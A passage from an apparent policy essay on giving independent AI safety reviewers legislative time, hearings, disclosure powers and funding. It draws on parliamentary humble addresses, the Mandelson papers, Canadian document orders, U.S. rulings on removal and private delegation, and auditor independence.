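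*Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. Trump had fired her because she was out of line with his administration's priorities, a ground the law did not allow. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. It held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be free to dismiss the officials who use it. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the court counted as executive power. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the commission's members.

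According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The three dissenting judges predicted chaos because the majority had left so many questions open.

On the day the Supreme Court let President Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, it did not let him fire Cook, a director of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference to the Fed's unusual history, which goes back to the country's first national banks. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Neither ground would protect a new AI agency much. It would have no such history,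 and a right to a hearing before dismissal might only delay the dismissal.

### More power, less protection

*Slaughter* leaves more room for reviewers than for regulators. The court noted that some offices have no executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. It also said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. An AI review body that belonged to Congress and could only investigate and raise subjects would fit this description fairly well.

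Members of the same body would be much easier to remove if Congress also let it fine developers or block a release. Supporters of stronger powers for reviewers would therefore have to accept less security of tenure, at least in the United States. This strengthens the case for reserved time, which gives reviewers less power than a regulator has but may let them keep protection from removal.

The court did not decide how far Congress can protect an advisory body inside the executive branch, even with explicit wording. Attaching the body to Congress may not settle the matter either. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, yet the administration has been asking an appeal court to let it remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. That case may depend on the office's administrative powers, which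 a pure review body would lack.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit presidential influence over commissions by other means, such as a quorum rule. Under such a rule, a commission could not act if the Senate refused to confirm the president's nominees. A quorum rule suits a regulator that Congress wants to restrain, but it would be a mistake for a body of critics, because firing enough members would silence the rest. The dismissed members of the privacy board said this had happened there. Any remaining reviewer should be able to use the reserved time alone.

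The president can't fire the staff of a private reviewer such as METR, but whoever runs the scheme could take away its slot, and a developer could end its access. A reviewer that loses access may keep its slot but have nothing new to report. An opposition party doesn't need the government's permission to read the newspapers or talk to constituents, so it can always find material for debates.

Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, and Parliament can protect any official it chooses from dismissal. The protection it gives varies widely. In 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs after Nutt had publicly argued that ecstasy and cannabis do less harm than alcohol. Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest,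 but Nutt did not get the job back. By contrast, a government can remove the head of the National Audit Office only with a vote in both Houses of Parliament, and it seldom has a majority in the House of Lords.

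## Forcing disclosure of secret or dangerous information

The head of the National Audit Office has a legal right to see government documents, but an opposition party can only ask the House of Commons to order papers from the government. An opposition day gives it time to do so. AI reviewers would often need papers too, and some of those papers would be much more dangerous to publish than anything MPs have demanded so far.

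### How a debate becomes an order

Ministers can let an ordinary opposition motion pass and then ignore it, but they can't safely do this with a humble address. The difference is in the wording. As PSA Parliaments (2017), a blog by political scientists, explained when Labour revived the procedure, opposition motions usually begin with something like "This House notes". Labour's motion on the Brexit papers instead asked for an address to the Queen. The procedure has four steps:

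1. The party uses an opposition day to propose that the monarch direct the government to lay certain papers before the House.
2. MPs debate the motion and vote. The government can oppose it, amend it or offer a compromise.
3. If the motion passes, officials collect the papers and decide what they think they must remove. Nobody sends the address to the palace any more.
4. If ministers hold papers back, MPs can complain to the Speaker of a contempt, meaning an obstruction of the House's work. If the Speaker sees an arguable case, MPs debate it ahead of other business and vote again.

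Erskine May's *Opposed returns* (2019), part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, says that a motion demanding papers must clearly identify them. MPs often used the power to demand papers until the middle of the nineteenth century, when governments began routinely publishing much more. No statute limits the power. In 2019 the Commons Procedure Committee declined to exempt any category of paper in advance, according to WiredGov's *Procedure Committee reviews “humble Address” procedure to demand papers*.

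The power is political, because no court will enforce the order. Lisvane (2026), a former clerk of the Commons, rates it "fairly effective" in *How Parliament rediscovered the power of the humble address*. He counts ten such motions from the Leader of the Opposition in the 2017 to 2019 session, four of which passed.

### The Brexit legal advice

On 13 November 2018 Labour used an opposition day to demand the Attorney General's full legal advice on the agreement to leave the EU. Governments normally keep such advice secret. But Theresa May had no majority, and Labour had the support of both her Democratic Unionist allies and Conservatives who disliked the agreement (Defty, 2018, *How did the Government end up in contempt of Parliament?*). The government let the motion pass without a recorded vote.

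Ministers then tried to satisfy the House with less than it had ordered. On 3 December they published a long overview of the legal position, and the Attorney General, Geoffrey Cox, explained it to the Commons. Six parties, including the Democratic Unionists, complained to the Speaker, who allowed a debate the next day. The government proposed sending the dispute to the Privileges Committee, which would have delayed the matter, and lost by 311 votes to 307. MPs then found ministers in contempt by 311 to 293, according to UK Parliament's *'Contempt motion' on publishing of legal advice* (2018). The government published the advice the day after the vote, 22 days after the original order.

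This was the first such finding against ministers in modern times, though Full Fact's *What do the government’s Brexit vote defeats mean?* notes that the motion carried no punishment. Ministers probably gave way because they had just lost two votes and could expect to lose a third.

Cox had asked MPs where the power would end, and whether it extended to the papers of the secret intelligence service. Defty answers that it ends where the majority wants it to. That is reasonable for legal advice, which mostly risked embarrassing the government. It is less reassuring for a document that explains how to make an AI model help with a weapon, because a majority can't take it back once it is public.

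### The Mandelson papers

In September 2025 Keir Starmer dismissed Peter Mandelson as ambassador to the United States over his friendship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On 4 February 2026 the Conservatives used an opposition day to demand all papers on the appointment. TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) gives the full terms, which covered the checks made beforehand, minutes of meetings, electronic messages between Mandelson and ministers, and any payments to him when he left.

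The government moved an amendment to exclude papers whose release would harm national security or international relations. The Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, would have decided which papers to exclude, with advice from an independent lawyer. Many Labour MPs did not trust this arrangement. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson Debate* (2026) records one of them, Clive Efford, asking whether the House could still change the amendment after the deadline. The Speaker was sympathetic, and within hours the prime minister proposed an extra line sending the sensitive papers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine MPs and peers who routinely read secret material. The motion then passed without a counted vote.

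In Prospect's *The prime minister has lost the trust of the Commons* (2026), a columnist ranked this among the most important events of recent constitutional history, because MPs had taken from ministers the decision on what was too secret to publish. In practice, ministers kept a good deal of control:

- On 26 February the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) reported that it had not received a single document.
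- On 5 March the Intelligence and Security Committee considered one document and approved the one redaction proposed in it. The government published its first batch of papers six days later.
- In May the committee finished ruling on 337 documents. It also said that officials were making other redactions "far too broadly", according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*.
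- On 1 June the government published a second batch, which the Cabinet Office's *Update on the Government response to the Humble Address motion* (2026) lists in three parts, 1,504 pages in all.
- On 26 November it published 85 more pages, according to the Cabinet Office.

Even then the government had not released everything. Three weeks earlier, Little (2026), the civil servant in charge of the Cabinet Office, had told the committee that the police still wanted some documents withheld to protect an investigation. The Speaker had said in February that the police could not dictate to the House, but ministers did as the police asked.

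The sharpest dispute was over redactions that the House had never authorised. The motion allowed exceptions only for national security and international relations, but officials also removed junior staff's names, other people's personal data and some legal advice, and withheld the file from Mandelson's security vetting. In Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), Jeremy Wright, the committee's deputy chair, expressed considerable sympathy with the reasons but insisted that ministers should have asked the House to change its order. The minister, Darren Jones, answered that nobody would speak frankly to vetting officers if politicians might read the interviews. Wright's committee could not make Jones hand over the file. According to Jones's *Closing Statement on the Humble Address* (2026), the committee's chair had come to agree with the government about the larger vetting documents by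 3 June.

The papers revealed a lot. Self (2026), in *Mandelson lobbied Morgan McSweeney on cabinet reshuffle*, reports that the November batch shows Mandelson, while ambassador, lobbying Starmer's chief of staff, Morgan McSweeney, about ministerial jobs. Lisvane credits the address with hastening Starmer's departure in July. But McSweeney resigned on 8 February, a month before the first papers came out, so the scandal and the debate were already doing damage by then.

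### Canada's green fund

A Canadian order for documents in 2024 did more to stop the House of Commons from working than to bring out information. On 4 June the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported serious failings at Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a foundation that gave public money to clean-technology companies. Two days later the Conservatives used an opposition day to propose that the government, the foundation and Hogan hand over their documents to the House's law clerk, who would pass them to the police. Justin Trudeau's Liberals had no majority, and the other parties carried the motion on 10 June.

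The government raised a serious objection, recorded by openparliament.ca, that the House may order papers for its own use but not for somebody else's. Hogan also objected, warning in The Hill Times' *MPs pass motion demanding disclosure of green fund records* that handing over her whole audit file "compromises my independence" and would discourage public bodies from giving her information freely.

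Some departments sent redacted papers or none. In September the Speaker found that they had, on the face of it, breached the House's rights, and suggested that a committee investigate. Debate on such a breach takes priority over nearly all other business and lasts as long as members want to speak. On 11 October a Conservative complained that the government's refusal had halted the House for over two weeks (House of Commons of Canada, *House of Commons Debates*, 2024). The Liberals replied that the Conservatives were prolonging debate on a motion the government was ready to accept. Both complaints were fair. The debate took up most of the autumn and ended only when Trudeau closed the session in January 2025, with the dispute over the redacted papers still unsettled.

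A reviewer who set off a dispute like this could delay the very AI bill that they wanted the legislature to pass.

### The Winnipeg laboratory

Canada had handled an earlier dispute better, though very slowly. In 2019 officials escorted two scientists out of the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which studies some of the world's most dangerous viruses. The government later dismissed them, and opposition parties wanted to know about their links with China. On 2 June 2021 the House ordered the Public Health Agency to hand over its papers unredacted, but the agency refused. The House summoned the agency's president, Iain Stewart, for a public reprimand, and the government asked a court to keep the papers secret. An election that September ended the order and the lawsuit.

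In 2022 four parties agreed instead that one MP from each would read the full papers in a secure room. If the MPs thought the public should see something the government had blacked out, three retired judges would decide how much could safely be released. In February 2024 the government published about 600 pages, nearly three years after the original order. The MPs concluded that most of the blacked-out passages had protected the agency from embarrassment rather than protecting national security.

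That conclusion is valuable because the people who reached it included a member of the governing party and had read both versions. Nobody outside the group could have known how much of the secrecy was justified. But the method depended on the parties' goodwill, and it would be far too slow for a dispute about an AI model that might be obsolete within a year.

### Every order needed a majority

An opposition party can't obtain papers by itself, even if it holds every opposition day. The orders of 2018, 2021 and 2024 passed because the government had no majority. In 2026 Starmer had a large majority, but his own MPs would not use it to protect him. Labour's demand for the Windrush papers failed because May's government voted against it.

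Reviewers who could compel disclosure on their own would have a power that no opposition party has. The National Audit Office has this power over bodies that spend public money, but an AI reviewer would be demanding a private company's records, perhaps while hoping for work from one of its competitors.

A more modest right would let the reviewer propose an order to disclose papers and guarantee a vote on it. This could achieve more than another debate, because ministers couldn't just abstain. They would have to hand over the papers, negotiate or ask their MPs to vote publicly for secrecy. Many would choose the public vote, and a reviewer whose finding few people understood would usually lose it.

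### Embarrassing, commercially secret and dangerous

In the invented case of the missing test, a developer's draft report leaves out a simulated attack on an electricity company. The case involves three kinds of information that need different treatment, though much of the argument about AI disclosure treats all unpublished information alike.

| Kind of information | In the case of the missing test | Treatment |
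|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing | The developer left out the only test that its safeguards failed | Publication |
| Commercially secret | How the developer trained the model and built its safeguards | Publication with these passages redacted |
| Useful to an attacker | The prompts that got past the safeguards, and the steps of the attack | A closed session |

Embarrassment is not a good reason for secrecy, and it is the reason organisations are least likely to admit. The developer would probably describe the omission as confidential, much as the Public Health Agency described its own failures as a matter of national security. One way to distinguish embarrassing information from legitimately confidential information is to ask what a competitor could do with a passage. A competitor could copy a training method, but it would gain very little from knowing that a test had gone badly, other than being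 able to tell customers about it.

Redaction works only if someone other than the owner of the secret checks it. At present, developers mostly decide what to cut from reviewers' reports. In the Mandelson case, an outside committee ruled on the security redactions but not on the others, which caused the argument. Retired judges could check redactions of commercial secrets, which courts deal with regularly. They would need technical advice on dangerous information, because a lawyer can't easily tell whether a paragraph about a virus or a power station would help an attacker or just repeats a textbook.

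Information can also become less dangerous over time. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, the prompts that exploited it may be merely embarrassing, so a closed record should have a review date. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

### Reaching a company's records

All four orders were aimed at governments or publicly funded bodies. Erskine May describes a long-standing practice of ordering papers only on public or official subjects. The power itself is wider, and committees may demand papers from companies and private individuals, but those demands are harder to enforce. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the EU, defied an order from the House to give evidence to a committee. *Will they come when you do call for them?* relates that the House formally admonished him the following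 April, and that within four months he was appointed the prime minister's chief adviser in Downing Street.

The Privileges Committee has proposed making it a crime to ignore a committee's summons, according to Equally Ours' *Committee of Privileges report*. Lisvane opposes criminal penalties because they would bring in the courts, and thinks most witnesses find that continued refusal hurts them more than giving in. That may be true of a British company with a reputation to protect in Westminster, but an AI developer in San Francisco could decide to accept a few bad headlines in London rather than comply.

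A parliament's power to force disclosure depends heavily on whether the person holding the information is in the country. In November 2018 a Commons committee wanted internal Facebook emails, but Facebook's chief executive had refused to appear before it. The head of an American company that was suing Facebook was visiting London with copies of the emails, which a Californian court had sealed. Parliament's officials went to his hotel and made him hand them over, and the committee published about 250 pages.

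MPs could get some AI records more easily, because the AI Security Institute is part of a government department. They could use a humble address to demand the institute's own test reports. But Hogan's warning applies even more strongly here, because developers give the institute access voluntarily. Canadian departments have a legal duty to cooperate with their auditor, while an AI company could stop sending models if its test results were read out in the Commons.

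In the United States, a congressional committee can subpoena a company, but the chair or a majority of members must agree. A law that made developers publish findings would also face two constitutional problems.

Forced disclosure can raise a compelled speech problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a service. Courts have been stricter about statements that imply guilt. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit struck down a requirement that some companies announce that their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in and around Congo. A duty to publish how many tests a model failed would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than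 a duty to call the model unsafe.

The other problem is that trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data a pesticide maker had given to regulators, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for revealing secrets it had promised to keep. The government owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing it might be published. Congress should therefore settle the rules on disclosure before developers hand anything over. Even that may not be enough, because in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies list the ingredients of each brand for the state, which could then publish the lists.

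These limits apply much less to confidential reports to a regulator or closed committee than to publication, so legislators have both a legal and a safety reason to prefer closed sessions.

### Whether a closed session is worth having

Reviewers' influence comes mostly from publicity, which a closed session takes away. No journalist hears the finding, the minister can refuse to discuss it, and the legislators who heard it can't tell anyone outside the session why they are worried. A government might even prefer closed sessions, because it could truthfully say it had listened while avoiding public pressure.

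In 2011 two American senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, knew as members of the Senate's intelligence committee that the government was secretly collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. They warned in open debate that people would be stunned and angry to learn how officials were interpreting the law, but they could not say what they meant. The programme continued until Congress ended it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order that proved it existed.

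Supporters of closed sessions can reply that the existence of a finding can be public even if its content is secret. Wyden and Udall tried something like this and failed, but it worked much better in the Mandelson affair. In April 2026 the public learned that the vetting service had recommended against clearing Mandelson and that the Foreign Office had cleared him anyway. People could see that this was serious without reading the interviews, and Emily Thornberry, the Labour chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, soon asked in the Commons how a clear warning had turned into an approval.

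The senators could say only that something was wrong, whereas in the vetting case people knew who had given the warning, what it recommended and who had overruled it. A public notice of a secret AI finding should be at least as specific as the information in the vetting case. In the case of the missing test, the notice could be that specific without helping anyone attack a power station. It could name the developer and the model, state that the draft report omitted a failed test involving an attack on infrastructure, and give the date the regulator learned of the omission and the date by which it must reply.

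Attackers can learn from a notice which model to try, so a short delay would be sensible if the developer is close to a fix. A notice can also be unfair to the developer, which might lose customers over a finding it can't rebut without revealing more. The closed committee could reduce this unfairness by reading the evidence and stating publicly whether it supports the reviewer's conclusion. John Hayes, a Conservative on the Intelligence and Security Committee, drew a useful distinction when he accused Jones of "confusing scrutiny with disclosure". Nine people who have read the papers can tell the public whether a redaction or a warning is justified without revealing what is in them.

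With a notice of this kind, closed sessions seem acceptable, but only for information that would help an attacker. The rules should also let reviewers publish anything they could have published before the session. Otherwise a developer or a minister could invite a critic to a closed session, hear the whole complaint, and then treat all of it as secret.

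## Who should hold the right, how often and where

Even a true and important finding about an AI model may do little good if the reviewer has no quick way to raise it, or can't afford to upset the developer. Reviewers' rights could take four forms:

- A legislative day: reviewers choose the subject of a debate, and an elected member moves the motion.
- A compulsory hearing: a committee has to hold a public session on a reviewer's finding.
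- A duty to reply: a regulator has to answer the finding in public by a deadline.
- A right to publish: the reviewer can publish the finding without the developer's consent.

### The missing test under each design

In the hypothetical case of the missing test, a reviewer finds on 1 February that a developer's draft report omits a failed safety test. The developer plans to release the model on 22 February. None of the four designs would stop the release by itself, but some would put useful pressure on the developer before then.

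Only MPs can move motions or speak in House of Commons debates, so a reviewer could choose the subject of a legislative day but would need an MP to open it. Petition debates already work this way, with a member of the Petitions Committee normally introducing the debate whether or not they agree with the petition. The rules could give the same job to the chair of the committee that covers science, so that a reviewer with an unpopular finding would not have to find a sympathetic MP.

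The timing is a bigger problem. Four evenly spaced days a year would be 13 weeks apart, so the chance of one falling in any particular three weeks is about 23 per cent. The Commons also usually takes a week or so off in the middle of February. If a day did fall in those three weeks, a minister would have to tell MPs before the release whether the government knew about the test. Otherwise the debate would take place in the spring, when the model was already on sale.

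Committees can hear from people who aren't members, so at a compulsory hearing the reviewer could explain the test in person. Suppose reviewers could call four hearings a year, each at ten working days' notice. A reviewer who gave notice on 2 February would get a hearing by 16 February, if the committee agreed to meet during the recess. Parliamentary privilege would also stop the developer from suing over the reviewer's evidence, even if the reviewer had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the developer could still end the reviewer's access the next day.

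The developer would probably correct its report before the hearing, because adding a paragraph about a failed test is much easier than explaining to MPs and journalists why it was left out. In the US House of Representatives, chairs decide which hearings their committees hold, but the House could adopt a rule requiring them to schedule these hearings. The House has to adopt its rules again every two years, so a new majority could easily drop the requirement.

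A statute can bind a regulator more firmly than a Commons resolution can bind a minister, as British super-complaints show. But the 90 days allowed for a super-complaint would run until 2 May, ten weeks after the release. A duty to reply would need a shorter deadline for a model that is about to go on sale, perhaps 14 days, so the regulator would have to answer by 15 February. That is enough time to ask the developer for its records but probably not to repeat a disputed test, and many regulators would be tempted to reply that they were looking into it. The law should therefore require the regulator to state, even in a hurried reply, whether it has read the test record and whether it objects to the release.

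The right to publish is the fastest. The reviewer could send the developer a draft on 2 February, allow a week to correct errors and remove anything useful to an attacker, and publish on 9 February. No official would have to respond, but customers could ask about the test, and California's Attorney General would know what to look for in the final report. The right would require a law that overrides confidentiality agreements. Most of the access developers now give is voluntary, so they might respond by letting fewer reviewers in. A right to publish would therefore work much better alongside a legal right of access.

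| Design | Earliest likely date | Probable effect by 22 February |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative day | A 23 per cent chance of a day before the release | Usually none, or a minister's answer at best |
| Compulsory hearing | 16 February | The developer corrects its report or defends the omission in public |
| Duty to reply in 14 days | 15 February | The regulator has asked for the records and published at least a partial answer |
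| Right to publish | 9 February | The public knows about the test, but no official has to act |

A legislative day is a poor way to deal with a single model, but it would suit a lasting problem, such as a government that keeps ignoring its own testers. A debate on that problem would be about as useful if it came two months later.

### What American law lets private reviewers do

Most reviewers belong to private organisations, and American courts limit the public powers such organisations can hold. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, because a government agency could approve, reject or change the proposals.

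The same distinction decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, mainly for poor and rural customers. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set what telecoms companies must pay. The non-profit Consumers' Research objected that the FCC simply approves whatever the company sends. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, reasoning that it did not matter how rarely the FCC changed the figures, as long as they had no effect without its approval.

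On this reasoning, private reviewers can recommend almost anything, and publishing a finding isn't a public power. Requiring the regulator to reply seems safe too, because Congress would impose the duty and the regulator would decide what to say. American agencies already have to respond when someone petitions them for a new rule. Whether reviewers could make a committee hold a hearing is less certain, and no court appears to have considered it. But each house of Congress sets its own procedures, and a hearing doesn't by itself oblige anyone outside Congress to do anything.

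A power to demand a developer's records would be much riskier. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a private body that Congress had set up to police doping and safety in horse racing. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, accepted the body's power to write rules because the Federal Trade Commission could now change them. But the court held it unconstitutional for the body to issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines without the commission's agreement.

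Another appeal court had upheld the same law six months earlier. Its judges thought the commission had the final say over enforcement as well as rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Supreme Court may yet have to settle the matter. Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the court's cases, lists a related petition on whether Congress should have followed the constitutional rules for appointing government officers. In the FCC case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned whether the limit on private bodies is a workable doctrine, according to a Harvard Law Review comment also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). For now, a reviewer who needs records would be wise to ask a committee or regulator to demand them.

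The FCC case also shows how giving reviewers more power could make them less independent. The court upheld the arrangement partly because the FCC appoints the company's directors and approves its budget. Reviewers under similar control would depend on the authority they were supposed to criticise. They can avoid this if their only public power is to start a procedure and someone else makes every decision.

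### Who pays the reviewer

The six companies in the White House accord are about to hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits, and one might hire a firm to assess controls that the firm helped design.

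Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would probably bring it customers and exclude some of its competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor's call for rules, openly makes the commercial argument that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The auditors may still be right, and cheap, careless audits are a real danger, but legislators should also hear from people who don't sell audits before setting requirements for auditors.

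Rules on who qualifies as a reviewer would apply to a very young profession. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) criticizes Illinois for requiring audits from a profession that does not exist. Strict qualifications could leave all the work to a few large firms, while loose ones would let in almost anyone.

A hired auditor also has a strong reason to stay quiet. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. Calling a hearing about the missing test would put $5 million at risk and gain the firm little except respect.

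Reviewers who refuse developers' money avoid this problem, but they may be tied to the industry in other ways. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that donors and job moves closely tie many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve organisations to the AI industry. For example, a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, and it doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding.

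The case against the AI Evaluator Forum's conflict-of-interest rules is stronger. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that they overlook recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, and that they can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, does rule out payment that depends on the findings. Future access isn't payment, but an evaluator that can't work without it may value it more than money.

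Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage's own institute, AVERI, illustrates how hard it is to find money unconnected to the industry. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its donors included current and former employees of AI developers and the AI Underwriting Company, which is involved in certifying AI agents.

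### A clearing house

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to separate the money from the choice of auditor. Congress would create a clearing house under government oversight, with three main jobs:

1. It would set minimum standards and accredit the auditors who met them.
2. It would collect fees from the developers that joined, to finance the audits.
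3. It would assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers could not choose their own.

The firm with $5 million at stake would be much freer to call a hearing under this system. The hearing would infuriate the developer, but the clearing house could send the firm to another developer the following month.

Joining would be voluntary, and a developer with something to hide would probably stay out unless it lost something by doing so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers a possible inducement. Under its scheme, developers that chose certification by a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection might persuade most developers to join, but a carelessly issued certificate could then deprive victims of their right to sue. A legal duty to join and pay would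 remove the need for such protection, if Congress were willing to impose one.

An auditor can also get worse after accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verification organisation's licence, which Fathom, an advocate of the model, sees as one of the bill's strengths. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected American auditors since the early 2000s. It found far fewer faults at the four largest firms in 2025 than in 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient or changed their methods, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

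A lax system could be worse than none if developers used a clean report to dismiss their critics. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Even a good reviewer depends on the developer's records. In the case of the missing test, the reviewer found the omission only because the developer had kept a record of the test. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

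Accredited reviewers could decide who gets the hearings by ranking the year's findings among themselves. The clearing house should not decide, because it would depend on fees from developers, which could leave if its choices embarrassed them. The legislature could pay the fairly small cost of organising the ranking. Ministers would then have no part in choosing their critics, and no single organisation would have a slot of its own.

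### Four hearings for forty concerns

To see the effect of a quota of hearings, suppose that reviewers come across 40 concerns a year, 4 of them serious. The reviewers can't be sure which are serious, but they flag 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the other 36. On average, they flag 3.6 serious concerns and 7.2 others, so about a third of their 11 or so flags are serious.

Eleven hearings would cover every serious concern that the reviewers had flagged, but about two-thirds of the time would go on the others. With only four hearings, the result depends on how reviewers choose:

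| How reviewers fill the four hearings | Serious concerns heard, on average |
|---|---|
| At random from all 40 concerns | 0.4 |
| At random from the 11 or so they flagged | 1.3 |
| At random from flags that a second reviewer confirms | About 2.5 |
| The most serious flag in each quarter of the year | About 2.6 |
| The four most serious flags of the whole year | 3.6 |

The second reviewer in this example confirms 80 per cent of the serious flags and 25 per cent of the rest. That nearly doubles the number of serious concerns heard, but only because the two reviewers make different mistakes. If both relied on the same faulty test, the second would confirm the first reviewer's false alarms.

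The last two rows assume that reviewers can rank their flags perfectly, which nobody can do. The difference between them is the loss caused by fixed dates. If two serious concerns arise in the same quarter, only one gets a hearing, while another quarter's hearing may go to something minor. If serious concerns arise at random over the year, fixed dates leave about one a year without a hearing. Reviewers could avoid some of this loss if they chose the dates themselves. They would then have to decide whether to use a hearing in February or save it for something worse in November, which is awkward but would make them think about how serious each finding is.

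The quota works less well when serious problems are rarer. If only 1 of the 40 concerns were serious, reviewers would flag about 9, and hearing four of those at random would catch the serious one only about 40 per cent of the time.

A fifth hearing would cover almost no additional serious concerns if the reviewers ranked them perfectly, but a third of one on average if they chose at random. On these numbers, a legislature that doubts the reviewers' judgement should give them more hearings or a better way of ranking concerns. A legislature annoyed by false alarms would probably cut the number of hearings instead.

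The seven or so flags without a hearing could still get a written answer from the regulator, which would cost legislators no time.

### Criticism by appointment

A committee that has to hear criticism four times a year might come to treat it as a ritual. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth give this objection some support. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three others, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three always shared the participant's preference for a low award. The third did one of these things:

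- agreed with everyone else
- sincerely argued for a high award
- argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated the participants' own ideas from those that repeated other people's.

*Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?* quotes an abstract reporting that people who had faced the sincere dissenter produced a larger share of original thoughts, considered the opposite side more and changed their own views more. The devil's advocate led people to think of more support for what they already believed. Since the arguments were the same, the difference presumably came from what participants believed about the person making them.

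Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied whether people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and measured how many solutions people suggested and how good they were. The sincere dissenter did better than every kind of devil's advocate, even one who really held the assigned view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This is the most worrying result for reserved time, because it suggests that even sincere critics may lose some of their effect if they seem to be speaking because it is their turn.

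Assigned criticism may still have some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, another formal method of disagreement, but took longer. The study compares two kinds of assigned dissent, so it doesn't show that either is as good as sincere dissent.

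Participants in Nemeth's psychology experiment could change their minds without embarrassment, but a minister who does so at a committee hearing may be reported on the evening news. However sincere the reviewers are, they might therefore have less effect on the minister than on committee members who have not yet taken a position.

Still, the experiments are a good reason to let reviewers leave a slot empty when they have nothing serious to report. This would also make legislators more likely to believe the next warning. Someone who believes a finding should present it, even if another reviewer is a better speaker or has waited longer.

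### Rivals and campaigners

A hearing just before a release could be very useful to the developer's competitors, who might fund a reviewer, pass on a damaging finding and suggest a date. Bak-Coleman notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's rules require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling one. A scheme with compulsory hearings should bar such control but still allow tips from rivals, because a rival's motive doesn't make a finding false. The reviewer should have to disclose where a tip came from and get a second reviewer to check it.

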